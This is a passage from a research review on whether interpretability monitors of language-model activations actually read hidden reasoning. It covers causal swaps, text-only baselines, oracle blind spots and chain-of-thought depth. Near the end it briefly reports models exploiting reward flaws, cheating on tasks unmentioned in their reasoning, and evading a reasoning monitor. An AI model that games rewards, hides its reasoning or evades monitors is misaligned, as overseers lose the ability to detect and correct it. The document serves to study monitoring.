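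| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens-aligned part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row tests how the remainder has its effect. After an edit to the remainder, later layers might compute the new concept and write it back in the form that the lens reads. The researchers blocked this by holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from the unedited run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the lens-aligned part.

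However, holding those coordinates fixed blocks the new concept and also keeps restoring the old one, which could override an edit that would otherwise have worked. The 6% may therefore underestimate what the remainder can do by itself, but the comparison between 61% and 28% doesn't have this problem.

This result means that a monitor could reconstruct most of an activation and still miss the part that matters for the answer. A description could account for all the rest of the activation but leave out China, while a much less complete description could include it.

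### One language, four tasks

The clearest evidence that a concept can be read from a model's activations without the model using it comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues replaced Spanish with French. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task about each passage and made the swap only in the activations at the question's tokens.

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
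|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to find another fact, such as the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer in essentially every trial of the first two tasks. It had little effect in the other two, although the language could be read about as well there. Wang and Reid found the same kind of difference between tasks in Qwen.

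In the last row, the model still detected the French sentence after the researchers had changed the representation to French. If it were comparing the sentence with that representation, it should have found no difference. It evidently uses other information, perhaps directly from the words of the passage, which the swap didn't change. So the model still uses the fact that the passage is Spanish when it continues the text or looks for a foreign sentence, but it doesn't seem to use the representation that the lens displays at the question.

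Whether a model uses a representation can even depend on which question it is asked. In another experiment, a sentence described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens direction for France from the early part of the layers where the lens works. The model could still name France when asked for the country, but when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often as before. It apparently needs this early representation to avoid saying France, but not to say it. Testing only the first question would have suggested that the model doesn't use the representation.

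### Earlier tests of the same idea

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, uses the grammatical properties that probes can read from its activations. For each property, such as part of speech, the researchers trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover the property. They then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt BERT's performance.

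*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) provided a theory for tests that exchange information instead of removing it. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "identify the animal, then look up the number of legs", and proposes where the network stores each variable. In an interchange intervention, the researcher copies the activations at one of these places from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the proposal is right, the network should give the same answer as the causal model does when the corresponding variable is swapped in the same way. When this holds across all such exchanges, the causal model is an abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out detail but correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

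Suppose we edit a prompt $b$ using activations from a prompt $s$. Let $z_s$ be the hidden variable of $s$, and let $g_b$ be the second step of the question in $b$. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs for which the edited model outputs } g_b(z_s)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

Changing the second prompt can solve the earlier problem with patching. We ask how many wings the animal that makes honey has, instead of how many legs, so the answer to the second prompt is 4. When we insert the activation from this prompt into the spider prompt, the model should output 6, the number of legs on a bee, if the activation represents the bee, and 4 if it represents the finished answer.

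Two later benchmarks use this kind of test to score interpretability methods. RAVEL, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), requires a method to change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. An edit that moves Paris to Asia should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answer about the language people speak there. A method that replaces Paris with Tokyo altogether would fail, because it would change both answers. The spider swap doesn't have this requirement, because its purpose is to replace the whole animal.

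One track of MIB, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), tests how well methods find where a model represents a given causal variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. Methods that used supervision to find the relevant directions did best, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. So even when a list of features is readable, it may not include one that represents the variable well.

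A high score on such a benchmark also doesn't prove that a method has found the units in which the model computes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a result in which untrained dictionaries of random directions matched trained ones on RAVEL. The edits worked even though the directions they used weren't learned from the model.

### Edits that leave the model in an unnatural state

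A swap may produce an activation that no ordinary prompt would. After the swap, the part that the lens reads represents an ant, while the rest still comes from a prompt about a spider. The model's response to this mixture may be weak evidence of how it normally works. The ant direction might activate a route to "6" that the model doesn't use when it answers the question without a swap.

The precise answers are the best evidence that the edit didn't just damage the model. General disruption hardly explains why 63 leads to 70 in one position and 133 in another. The controls of matching size are also evidence against damage, as is the Spanish passage, which the model continued fluently after the edit. These results make damage unlikely, but they don't fully rule out that the edit works through a route the model doesn't normally use, because such a route could also give precise answers.

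In the experiment with 192 trials, doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, but it also moved the activations further from their usual range. The invited review says that the lens's directions contain errors, which probably matter more for interventions than for reading. An ablation may remove only part of the concept, and using a stronger edit to compensate also amplifies the error.

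### Backup routes

An edit can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model uses the concept. The model may have a second copy of the spider representation, or may compute it again in a later layer.

Wang and Reid observed this in Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times. They removed the direction for a concept that the question depended on, but only in the second round, and all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. This doesn't prove that the model didn't need the concept at that stage, because the next round could apparently restore one missing direction. It apparently couldn't restore ten, since only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct when they removed the ten lens directions that best reconstructed each activation, again only in the second round. Removing ten random token directions left at least 87% of answers intact.

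The recovery was visible in trials where their second-round swap failed. The new answer's median rank was 7 at the end of that round and dropped to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. Continuing the swap through all the remaining rounds raised the success rate from 21% to 38%.

Ordinary transformers don't repeat their layers, but their later layers can still recover a concept from earlier tokens or from parts of the activation that the edit missed. This is why Gurnee and colleagues usually make their swaps at every token position and over a range of layers. For the same reason, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The failed swap in the language experiment is more convincing than most failures because the same kind of swap, on the same passages, changed the answers to the other two tasks.

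### A causal lens in a causal test

The Jacobian lens has a built-in advantage in these tests because its directions come from measurements of how activations affect the model's output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the lens as a first-order approximation of that effect. Gurnee and colleagues report that, on two-hop questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating those of the logit lens or tuned lens. Part of that difference may reflect how they built the lens.

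This objection is weaker for swaps. The lens's direction for "ant" is the one that tends to make a model output "ant". If the swap had worked only through this tendency, the model should have completed the spider prompt with "ant". It produced "6", so the later layers must have processed the change further.

The lens also doesn't measure whether a concept affects the model's answer to the current prompt. Its matrix is an average over other texts and stays the same for every prompt, so it can display a concept that doesn't affect the answer to this one. It showed "Spanish" during the continuation task, where swapping the language had no effect, so a causal test can contradict what one might infer from the lens. Wang and Reid's claim that the lens detects only concepts that are currently influencing the next token therefore seems too strong, though it could explain why the lens found so few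 of the words that models were supposed to hold in memory.

The most direct reply is to run the test without the lens. For the arithmetic prompt, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over many prompts in which the first intermediate result was 21, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages at one layer at a time. In Opus 4.5, this changed the answer only around the depth at which the lens had ranked 21 first. Equivalent edits to 42 and to the final result also changed the answer at the depths where the lens had shown those numbers.

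A concept may still have its effect through a format other than the lens's. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the state that determined a model's decisions lay outside the part that the Jacobian lens describes. For a Llama model, the 25 largest sparse autoencoder features per layer carried 75% of the effect of swapping the full state, and the remainder also carried most of it. A monitor limited to the lens's vocabulary could therefore miss a state that determines the model's decisions.

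### Questions chosen because the lens could read them

Before swapping a hidden concept, Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that it appeared in the lens. The success rates of 54% to 70% therefore don't measure how often the method would work on two-hop questions in general. If the lens showed the hidden concept on 60% of a new set of questions, and swaps succeeded on 70% of those, we would have confirmed both reading and use on only 42% of the set.

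The screening is reasonable for testing whether the model uses a concept that the lens has reported, but it is a problem if we want to know how often the lens would find the concepts that a model uses. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* avoids this problem by attempting a swap on every question in its benchmark, whether or not the method had found the concept there. This may partly explain why its success rates are lower in most models, although the models, concepts and scoring also differ. The paper acknowledges that the model may not represent some of the implied concepts.

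A fairer design would use interventions to check the answer key before scoring any monitor. Researchers could edit the model with independently built directions, such as the averaged differences for the arithmetic prompt, and keep the questions where the edit produces the predicted answer. They could then run every monitor on those questions, including activation verbalizers, which report words and don't directly supply a direction to swap. The resulting set would still overrepresent concepts that a simple edit can change. A question that fails the check would have to count as unresolved, since the model may have used the concept in a way the edit didn't affect.

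## Telling a reading of the model from a guess based on the prompt

An activation verbalizer that outputs "spider" may have solved the riddle itself instead of reading the answer from the monitored model, and its output would match the answer key either way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer in their NLAs "could in principle perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". They also expect that a language model given the full text would do well on all five tests they used to track training. Those tests can therefore compare NLAs with each other, but they can't show that an NLA reveals more than the text does.

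### Passing a benchmark without the activations

Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested whether existing benchmarks require such information using six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA received the question and Llama 3.1 8B's activations on a text that mentioned the country. For comparison, an ordinary copy of Llama received the question and the text itself. Both were right 64% of the time on average, while Patchscopes scored 38%.

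Equal scores don't show that the verbalizer worked from the text, so the researchers checked whether it could have done so. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's accuracy on the six kinds of question again averaged 64%, so the activations contained enough of the text to answer the questions. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were worse, and the method matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks when it used them.

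In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested a different baseline, which involves no training. They gave GPT-4o mini a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text around it. To interpret a new activation, GPT-4o mini looks up similar ones and works out what their texts have in common, without seeing the text that produced the new one. In naming the main concepts of a passage, this method's coverage was 1.6 times that of an activation oracle. A monitor can do well on tasks like this by finding out what the text is about, without reading any result of the monitored model's reasoning.

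### Invented people

A better test uses facts that only the monitored model has learned. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as country and favourite food, and fine-tuned Llama on their biographies. In the first version, people's names hinted at their attributes. The verbalizer, which had not learned the biographies, gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained the model on the new biographies, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the model had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

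In another version, all the names and attributes were made up. The table shows the verbalizer's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes, by which model had learned the facts.

| Monitored model learned the facts | Verbalizer learned the facts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% |
| No | Yes | 27% |

In the last row, the monitored model knew nothing about these people, so a faithful verbalizer should have done no better than guessing. Guessing explains some of the 27%, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in the versions used for the last two rows. But the verbalizer did about as well as it did when the model had learned the facts. A linear probe trained on the informed model's activations averaged only 25%, so the facts may also have been hard to read from these activations by any method.

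The activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues tried on secret words passed a similar test, because they couldn't know the words from their own training. They also read only the activation on the marker that introduces the assistant's reply, before the model has given any hints. An oracle that names the word under these conditions must be getting it from the activation.

One of the most impressive results for NLAs is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study that described those flaws. Agents with an NLA discovered, without access to the training data, that the model had learned about the flaws. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made the NLA from the same model, so the verbalizer's weights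 also contained knowledge of the study. The NLA mentioned the study most often at the start of the assistant's reply, which suggests that the mentions depended at least partly on the activation. Applying the same NLA to a model that was not trained on those documents would show how often the NLA mentions the study anyway.

### The same words in a different context

Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words near an activation, which makes it good at recovering text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* called this issue text inversion and tested for it by giving Qwen3 32B pairs of problems. One problem in a pair might describe a swimming pool as 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, while the other gave only its area, omitting information the model needed. The researchers then looked for neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that fitted the model's written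 reasoning about either version.

The oracle received activations from the same words in both contexts, and its classification was the same in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where the problem was complete. This is good evidence that the oracle was responding to the words, but it doesn't prove that the oracle failed to detect information present in the activations, because nobody had established that the model represents the gap in the problem while it writes "No, because it's a".

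When the oracle had to predict the result of an arithmetic problem from the model's activations, its output also included 10 and 12 for every problem, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. If the test had used a small set of problems whose answers happened to include 10 and 12, this would have looked like partial success.

In another experiment, the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the model's activations. The model's text hardly changed, and a language model that read only the text detected no difference, but the oracle did. Oracles can therefore pick up some information that isn't in the text, but it is hard to know whether they did so in a particular case.

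### Competition problems answered at once

An evaluation from June 2026 tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reflect its actual reasoning. The researchers gave open models about 900 competition math problems, roughly 600 from US middle schools and 300 from Hungarian high schools, and required an immediate answer. The prompt contained ten worked examples and repeated each problem five times, which helped the models slightly. The researchers then examined the NLA's description of the activation at the last token before the answer. They used open NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and ran a separate test with an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B.

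Most of the problems were too hard for the models. Gemma answered 15% correctly and Llama 18%. The analysis therefore concentrated on the 123 easiest problems, of which each of these two models solved 45. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions on several points:

- **Output:** whether a reader could tell what the model was about to answer.
- **Method:** whether the description indicated how the model tried to solve the problem.
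- **Values:** whether it gave the intermediate results.
- **Coherence:** whether these added up to a line of reasoning that led to the output.

One of the best descriptions, from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Few descriptions were this good. They often mentioned the right output, but usually among other candidates, and the methods and values seldom formed a coherent argument. Of 763 wrong answers, only two had a description that explained the error fairly clearly.

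Even a good description could be a confabulation, because a verbalizer that recovers the problem and guesses the output can make up plausible steps between them. The researchers therefore tested whether the NLA's descriptions led to better reconstructions of the activation than descriptions that a model could reasonably make up from the problem and the output alone. Better reconstructions would have shown that the NLA's descriptions contained something more, but the reconstructions were no better.

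The Qwen NLA also failed a simpler check. When the researchers changed only the key number in a problem, the NLA's reconstructions carried almost no information about which number the problem contained. The reconstructions did distinguish one problem from another, so the NLA evidently captured the topic but not the values needed for the calculation.

The researchers also used the descriptions to correct mistakes. One problem asks for the smallest $n$ for which $2^n - 1$ and $2^n + 1$ are both composite, meaning not prime. The answer is 6, which gives 63 and 65, but Gemma answered 561. According to the NLA, Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, a kind of composite number that behaves like a prime in a common test, and 561 is the smallest of these. The researchers edited the description to mention powers of two with composite neighbours, converted both versions into activations, and added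 the difference to Gemma's activation. Gemma then gave the right answer.

This correction is only weak evidence that the description identified the cause of the mistake. When the researchers tried similar edits on 65 promising problems, they corrected 11, but a vector from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough by itself to make Gemma give the right answer. The description of the mistake was also easy to guess. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed it from the problem and the wrong answer, and Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts when asked to make up a description.

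The oracle's answers were less noisy than the NLAs' descriptions and clearly showed a method or value somewhat more often. However, the oracle sometimes wrote a fluent solution to a different problem that happened to end in the same number. When it had access to activations from the problem's text, it did the mathematics itself and wrote out a solution even if the monitored model had got the problem wrong. Some of what it made up misled the graders.

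These results don't establish that the models' reasoning was present at the layer the NLAs read. That layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model, and probes trained there on limited data predicted the first token of Gemma's output no better than always choosing "1". Gemma may not have settled on an answer by that point. Competition problems can also be solved in several ways, so the graders had to judge whether the steps were plausible. A prompt such as "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has a much clearer answer key, especially if an intervention has confirmed the order of the steps.

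### What the tools add to the transcript

A monitor might also help explain why a model behaved as it did. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on thousands of unexpected behaviours that an AI agent had found in models' responses to ordinary prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The agent's hypothesis was that the parameter names had caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of responses with the error from 26 of 30 to one.

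Each such experiment provides a question with a known answer. A second agent, the predictor, receives the transcript and a proposed edit and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Edits counted as true cases if they had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and as false cases if they had changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also send up to five queries to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives the predictors' AUROC on 1,294 questions, where 0.5 is chance.

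| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's much worse. Using more queries, other prompts or a different monitored model didn't help either.

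The tools did affect individual predictions. Gemma once wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeated this idea without mentioning the surrounding code. This suggested, correctly, that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without that code. In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor that used them concluded that Gemma had recalled one. But Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, as the transcript-only predictor suspected.

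The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but rarely connected them. They included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect. Vaguer clues were more common for these edits than for the others (47% against 30%), but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

This experiment measures how much information a reading adds beyond the text, not whether the reading is correct. A monitor that correctly reported "spider" would get no credit if someone could infer the spider from the transcript. The questions are also about causes, and a concept can be present in the activations without causing the behaviour. So the readings could be accurate, but the result gives no evidence that they explain what the model did.

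Karvonen and colleagues applied the same comparison to four published case studies from the original NLA paper. They described only the model's behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In at least 60% of samples for each case, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three guesses. They also point out that most case studies in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, don't include a comparison with just reading the transcript. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the evidence came from the tool.

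### Concepts an oracle learns not to report

A monitor can also fail to report a concept that is plainly there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tested oracles on copies of Qwen3 8B that each kept one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". It found that oracles trained on a model's own activations read that model worse than other oracles did. The researchers compared three kinds of oracle in the condition with the clearest effect.

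| Model whose activations the oracle was trained on | How often it named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model, which has no secret | 94% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% |

The blind spot was specific to the word. When one model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, oracles trained on "leaf" activations gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and oracles trained on "moon" activations did the reverse. A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's internal state far more often than chance, so the information was still present. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the missing word.

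A likely explanation is that the secret leaves a trace in nearly every activation such an oracle is trained on, whatever the right answer is. The trace doesn't help predict the answer, so the oracle learns to ignore it. If so, oracles could also learn to ignore any other trait that a model shows all the time. In another experiment, oracles trained on small models with a constant preoccupation, such as Italian food, rarely identified it.

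### Controls for a fair test

These failures suggest four controls for testing a verbalizer on hidden variables.

1. **A text-only baseline.** A language model at least as capable as the verbalizer should answer the same questions from the prompt alone. Researchers should also run the verbalizer without activations. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle with no activations sometimes revealed more about topics censored in China than the same oracle with them.
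2. **Facts that the monitored model knows and the monitor doesn't.** Researchers can make the verbalizer from the original model and teach the facts only to the copy under study. They should also reverse the arrangement, as Li and colleagues did, to see whether the verbalizer reports facts that the monitored model lacks.
3. **Matched prompts with different hidden values.** The wording should stay the same while the value changes, so that a guess based on the wording can't be right every time.
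4. **A check for blind spots.** If an independent probe or intervention shows that the concept is present, the verbalizer should be able to name it. Otherwise its silence on other prompts means little.

The third control is strictest when the whole prompt is identical. In the swimming pool test, the words at the reading position matched but the earlier text differed, so an oracle could have passed by recovering the earlier text. To rule this out, researchers can use two copies of a model that have learned different facts, such as the pair in which Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala or Python, and ask both the same question about the language's creator. If the verbalizer's report depends only on the prompt, it names Scala with some probability $p$ and Python with some probability $q$, whichever copy it is reading. Since $p + q \le 1$, its chance of being right about both copies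 is

$$p\,q \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A verbalizer that guesses from the prompt reaches this limit only if it divides its guesses evenly between the two correct languages. If it spreads them evenly over ten languages, its chance of being right about both copies is 1%, and if it always gives the same answer, the chance is zero. A verbalizer that reads the language from the activations could be right about both copies every time.

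Each copy needs to be trained on many people with different favourite languages. If a copy were trained only on Nadia, fine-tuning might leave a trace of "Scala" in all its activations, and the verbalizer could report Scala even if the model had recalled nothing about her.

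## Why research starts with a single forward pass before chain of thought

Nearly all the tasks described so far require an immediate answer, although leading models usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. Starting with immediate answers makes monitors easier to test but leaves out much of what these models do.

### Nothing on the page to copy

Suppose a model responds to the spider prompt by writing "The animal is a spider. Spiders have". A monitor that reads the activation on "have" can report "spider" because the word is already in the model's input. It could do the same if the model had been given this text and had never worked out which animal spins webs. To test whether the monitor can read unspoken reasoning, we would have to restrict it to the tokens before "spider", and each further step the model writes would create the same problem.

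If the model has to answer at once, it writes no reasoning that could reveal the hidden variable. The prompt can still reveal it, though, so activation verbalizers need a text-only baseline even on single-pass tasks.

### One edit, one effect

A forward pass always produces the same probabilities for a given prompt, apart from rounding errors. If a swap raises the probability of "6" from 2% to 70%, one run with the swap and one without are enough to establish its effect on that prompt.

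When a model writes out its reasoning, it normally draws each token at random from its probabilities, so the same prompt leads to different texts and sometimes to different answers. Suppose a swap raises the share of responses with a certain answer from 60% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{0.1^2} \approx 353$$

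responses with the swap and as many without it.

Researchers can avoid the randomness of sampling by always taking the most probable token, but the effect of the edit is still hard to isolate. If the swap makes the model write "ant" instead of "spider", every later token depends on that word, and the model may correct the mistake two sentences later. The final answer then reflects both the edit and everything the model wrote after it. Researchers can isolate the edit's effect by supplying the same written reasoning in both runs, but then they are no longer testing how the model reasons when it writes its own text.

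### A limit on the number of steps

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) defined a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written sentence. They calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a tool that does the same for other neural networks.

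The result depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that refines its text over repeated rounds instead of writing one token at a time. The model's upper bound is 608,016 steps of calculation, 28.6 times the figure for the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can interpret the states passed between rounds, the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma figure.

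The limit is useful for these tasks because it keeps the search small. A two-hop question answered in one pass has one hidden variable, somewhere in a few dozen layers. But the limit is tighter for some models than for others. If GPT-6 Astra reuses its layers, as the technology news site Forkast also reports, the number of steps it can take without writing depends on both how many layers it has and how many times it runs them.

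### What a reader of the text would miss

A concept monitor is most useful where reading the written reasoning fails, and reasoning within a single pass is the clearest case.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning leaves out things that matter. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether frontier models cheat on tasks and described their written reasoning as usually but not always legible to humans. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. This doesn't prove that they reasoned about it silently, since a model can take a forbidden shortcut without considering whether it is allowed. In some runs, a model wrote about whether a step counted as cheating, then took it anyway.

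When testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, according to Forkast. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Those are the tasks a model is most likely to be able to do in a single forward pass.

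### When is the variable hidden?

If the model has to answer the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" immediately, the hidden variable is B, which equals 5, and the answer key needs only one entry.

With chain of thought, the model might write "B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + 5, A = 6". It may have worked out B while reading the problem, or only just before writing "B = 5". When it gets to "A = 1 + 5", it can recall B's value, compute it again or copy it from the text it has already written. In another response to the same prompt, it may write "A = 6" straight away and never state B.

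The answer key therefore has to specify a time and a response as well as a value. If $\tau_s$ is the token at which response $s$ first states the value, we should score readings from before $\tau_s$ separately from later ones, because a monitor can get the value from the text once it has been stated. We also need many responses to each prompt, since $\tau_s$ varies between responses and some never state the value.

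This problem comes from *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), in which Kudo, Aoki and colleagues investigated when models compute such values. They distinguish Think-to-Talk, where a model reaches the answer first and its written steps explain it afterwards, from Talk-to-Think, where the model works out the answer as it writes. They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum from the training problems appeared in the test, so the probes couldn't simply memorise results.

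The table gives the best accuracy at any layer and position for Qwen2.5-7B, as reported in the version published in 2026 as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. All values are single digits.

| Variable | Before the written reasoning begins | After it begins |
|---|---|---|
| B, when the problem states its value | 100% | 100% |
| B = 2 + 3, needed for the answer | 50.5% | 100% |
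| A = 1 + B, the answer | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| C = 4 + 5, in a similar problem that doesn't need it | 43.7% | 23.7% |

Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed once a probe is more than 90% accurate. By this standard, the model began to write before it had computed any of the values that required calculation and were needed for the answer. Eight other models showed the same pattern on the problem with A and B. They conclude that the models mostly used Talk-to-Think.

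The 50.5% for B is far above the 17.9% for A, so the activations contained some information about B before the model wrote anything. The model may have finished the sum in about half of the problems, or it may have had only partial information in most of them, such as the approximate size of the result. A monitor that reported "5" at that point could be right, even though the value would count as not yet computed under a 90% threshold.

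The probes' accuracy for each variable rose only a few tokens before the value appeared in the text, so a monitor could name the value only slightly before a reader could. The value can also change over time. When Llama 3.2 3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had often found the right one at an earlier step. If the answer key had one value per problem, the later reading would count as an error, although both readings could correctly describe the model at the time they were taken.

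Kudo and colleagues also tested which activations the answer depends on by replacing some of them with activations from another problem. After the model had written its reasoning, replacing activations on that reasoning changed the final answer, but replacing activations on the original problem did not. The last part of the reasoning had the most influence. So the model seems to have relied on what it had written.

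However, the researchers chose problems that the models would need written steps to solve. A model that can answer the spider question in one pass might have "8" ready before it writes its first word, and its written steps might then play no part in the answer. The results on arithmetic can't rule this out.

### Damaging the activations of a model that writes

If models store intermediate results in the text they write, damaging their internal representations should hurt their performance less when they can write. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token, over a range of layers, and measured its performance on fourteen tasks. The ablation hardly affected tasks such as sentiment classification, but the heaviest version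 reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model's performance held up substantially better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the model having less need to hold the steps internally when it writes them down.

Part of the difference may come from the ablation method, which spared the directions for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output so that it could still produce its next word. This protects the direction for "5" when the model is about to write "B = 5". In a direct answer, 5 is an intermediate result that the model isn't about to output, so the ablation can remove it. Written reasoning also gives the model more chances to correct an error.

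If the researchers' explanation is right, a monitor should find fewer hidden variables when a model writes out its reasoning, and reporting none will more often be correct. A monitor's miss rate on direct answers can't be assumed to hold for written reasoning.

### Several passes without text

Some experimental models reason over several passes without writing anything. Coconut and CODI, two methods for training such models, feed the final activation at one position back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. CODI first passes it through a small additional network. These latent-reasoning models let researchers test monitors on longer reasoning that leaves no text to copy.

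In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B with both methods, giving each model six latent steps. They first checked whether the models needed these steps. The steps mattered on maths problems, but on two sets of logic problems the models almost always gave the same answer without them, so a monitor that found no reasoning in the steps on those logic problems could well be right.

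In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model must work out how long she needs for 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected intermediate results are 30 and 40, and the answer is 70. The researchers used the logit lens to get the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent step, then searched them for a complete correct solution in a possible order. They found one in 93% of the problems that the Coconut version of GPT-2 answered correctly, and in 65% to 71% of those that the other three models answered correctly.

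For these figures, the search could take the numbers it needed from the question. When every number had to appear in the latent steps, the rates fell to 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the others. So most of the models represented the results of calculations but not the numbers that went into them. As a control, the researchers searched for five solutions to unrelated problems of the same length. They found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases, so chance matches in the long lists of tokens don't explain most of the successes.

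Both methods train models on written solutions, which may be why the latent steps resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models without this training could be harder to interpret.

Longer chains were already harder to read in Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, a study of a three-layer CODI model. Their task starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies and adds, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

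$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

Here $s_t$ is the running result and $x_t$ is the next input. The researchers could decode every intermediate result when there were two or three steps, but could reliably decode only the last one or two when there were four or more.

The probes may not be at fault for the missing results, because the task often discards information about early results. If $x_t$ is 10, for example, then 7 and 12 both lead to 21, because 71 and 121 have the same remainder. A model can therefore sometimes do well without the early results, even though the input determines them, as with the parity of 38 + 57. When Liang and Pan divided by a prime number instead, multiplying by any number except zero no longer discarded information. The model's accuracy dropped, and the probes could no longer decode the intermediate results.

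### The same monitors on written and unwritten reasoning

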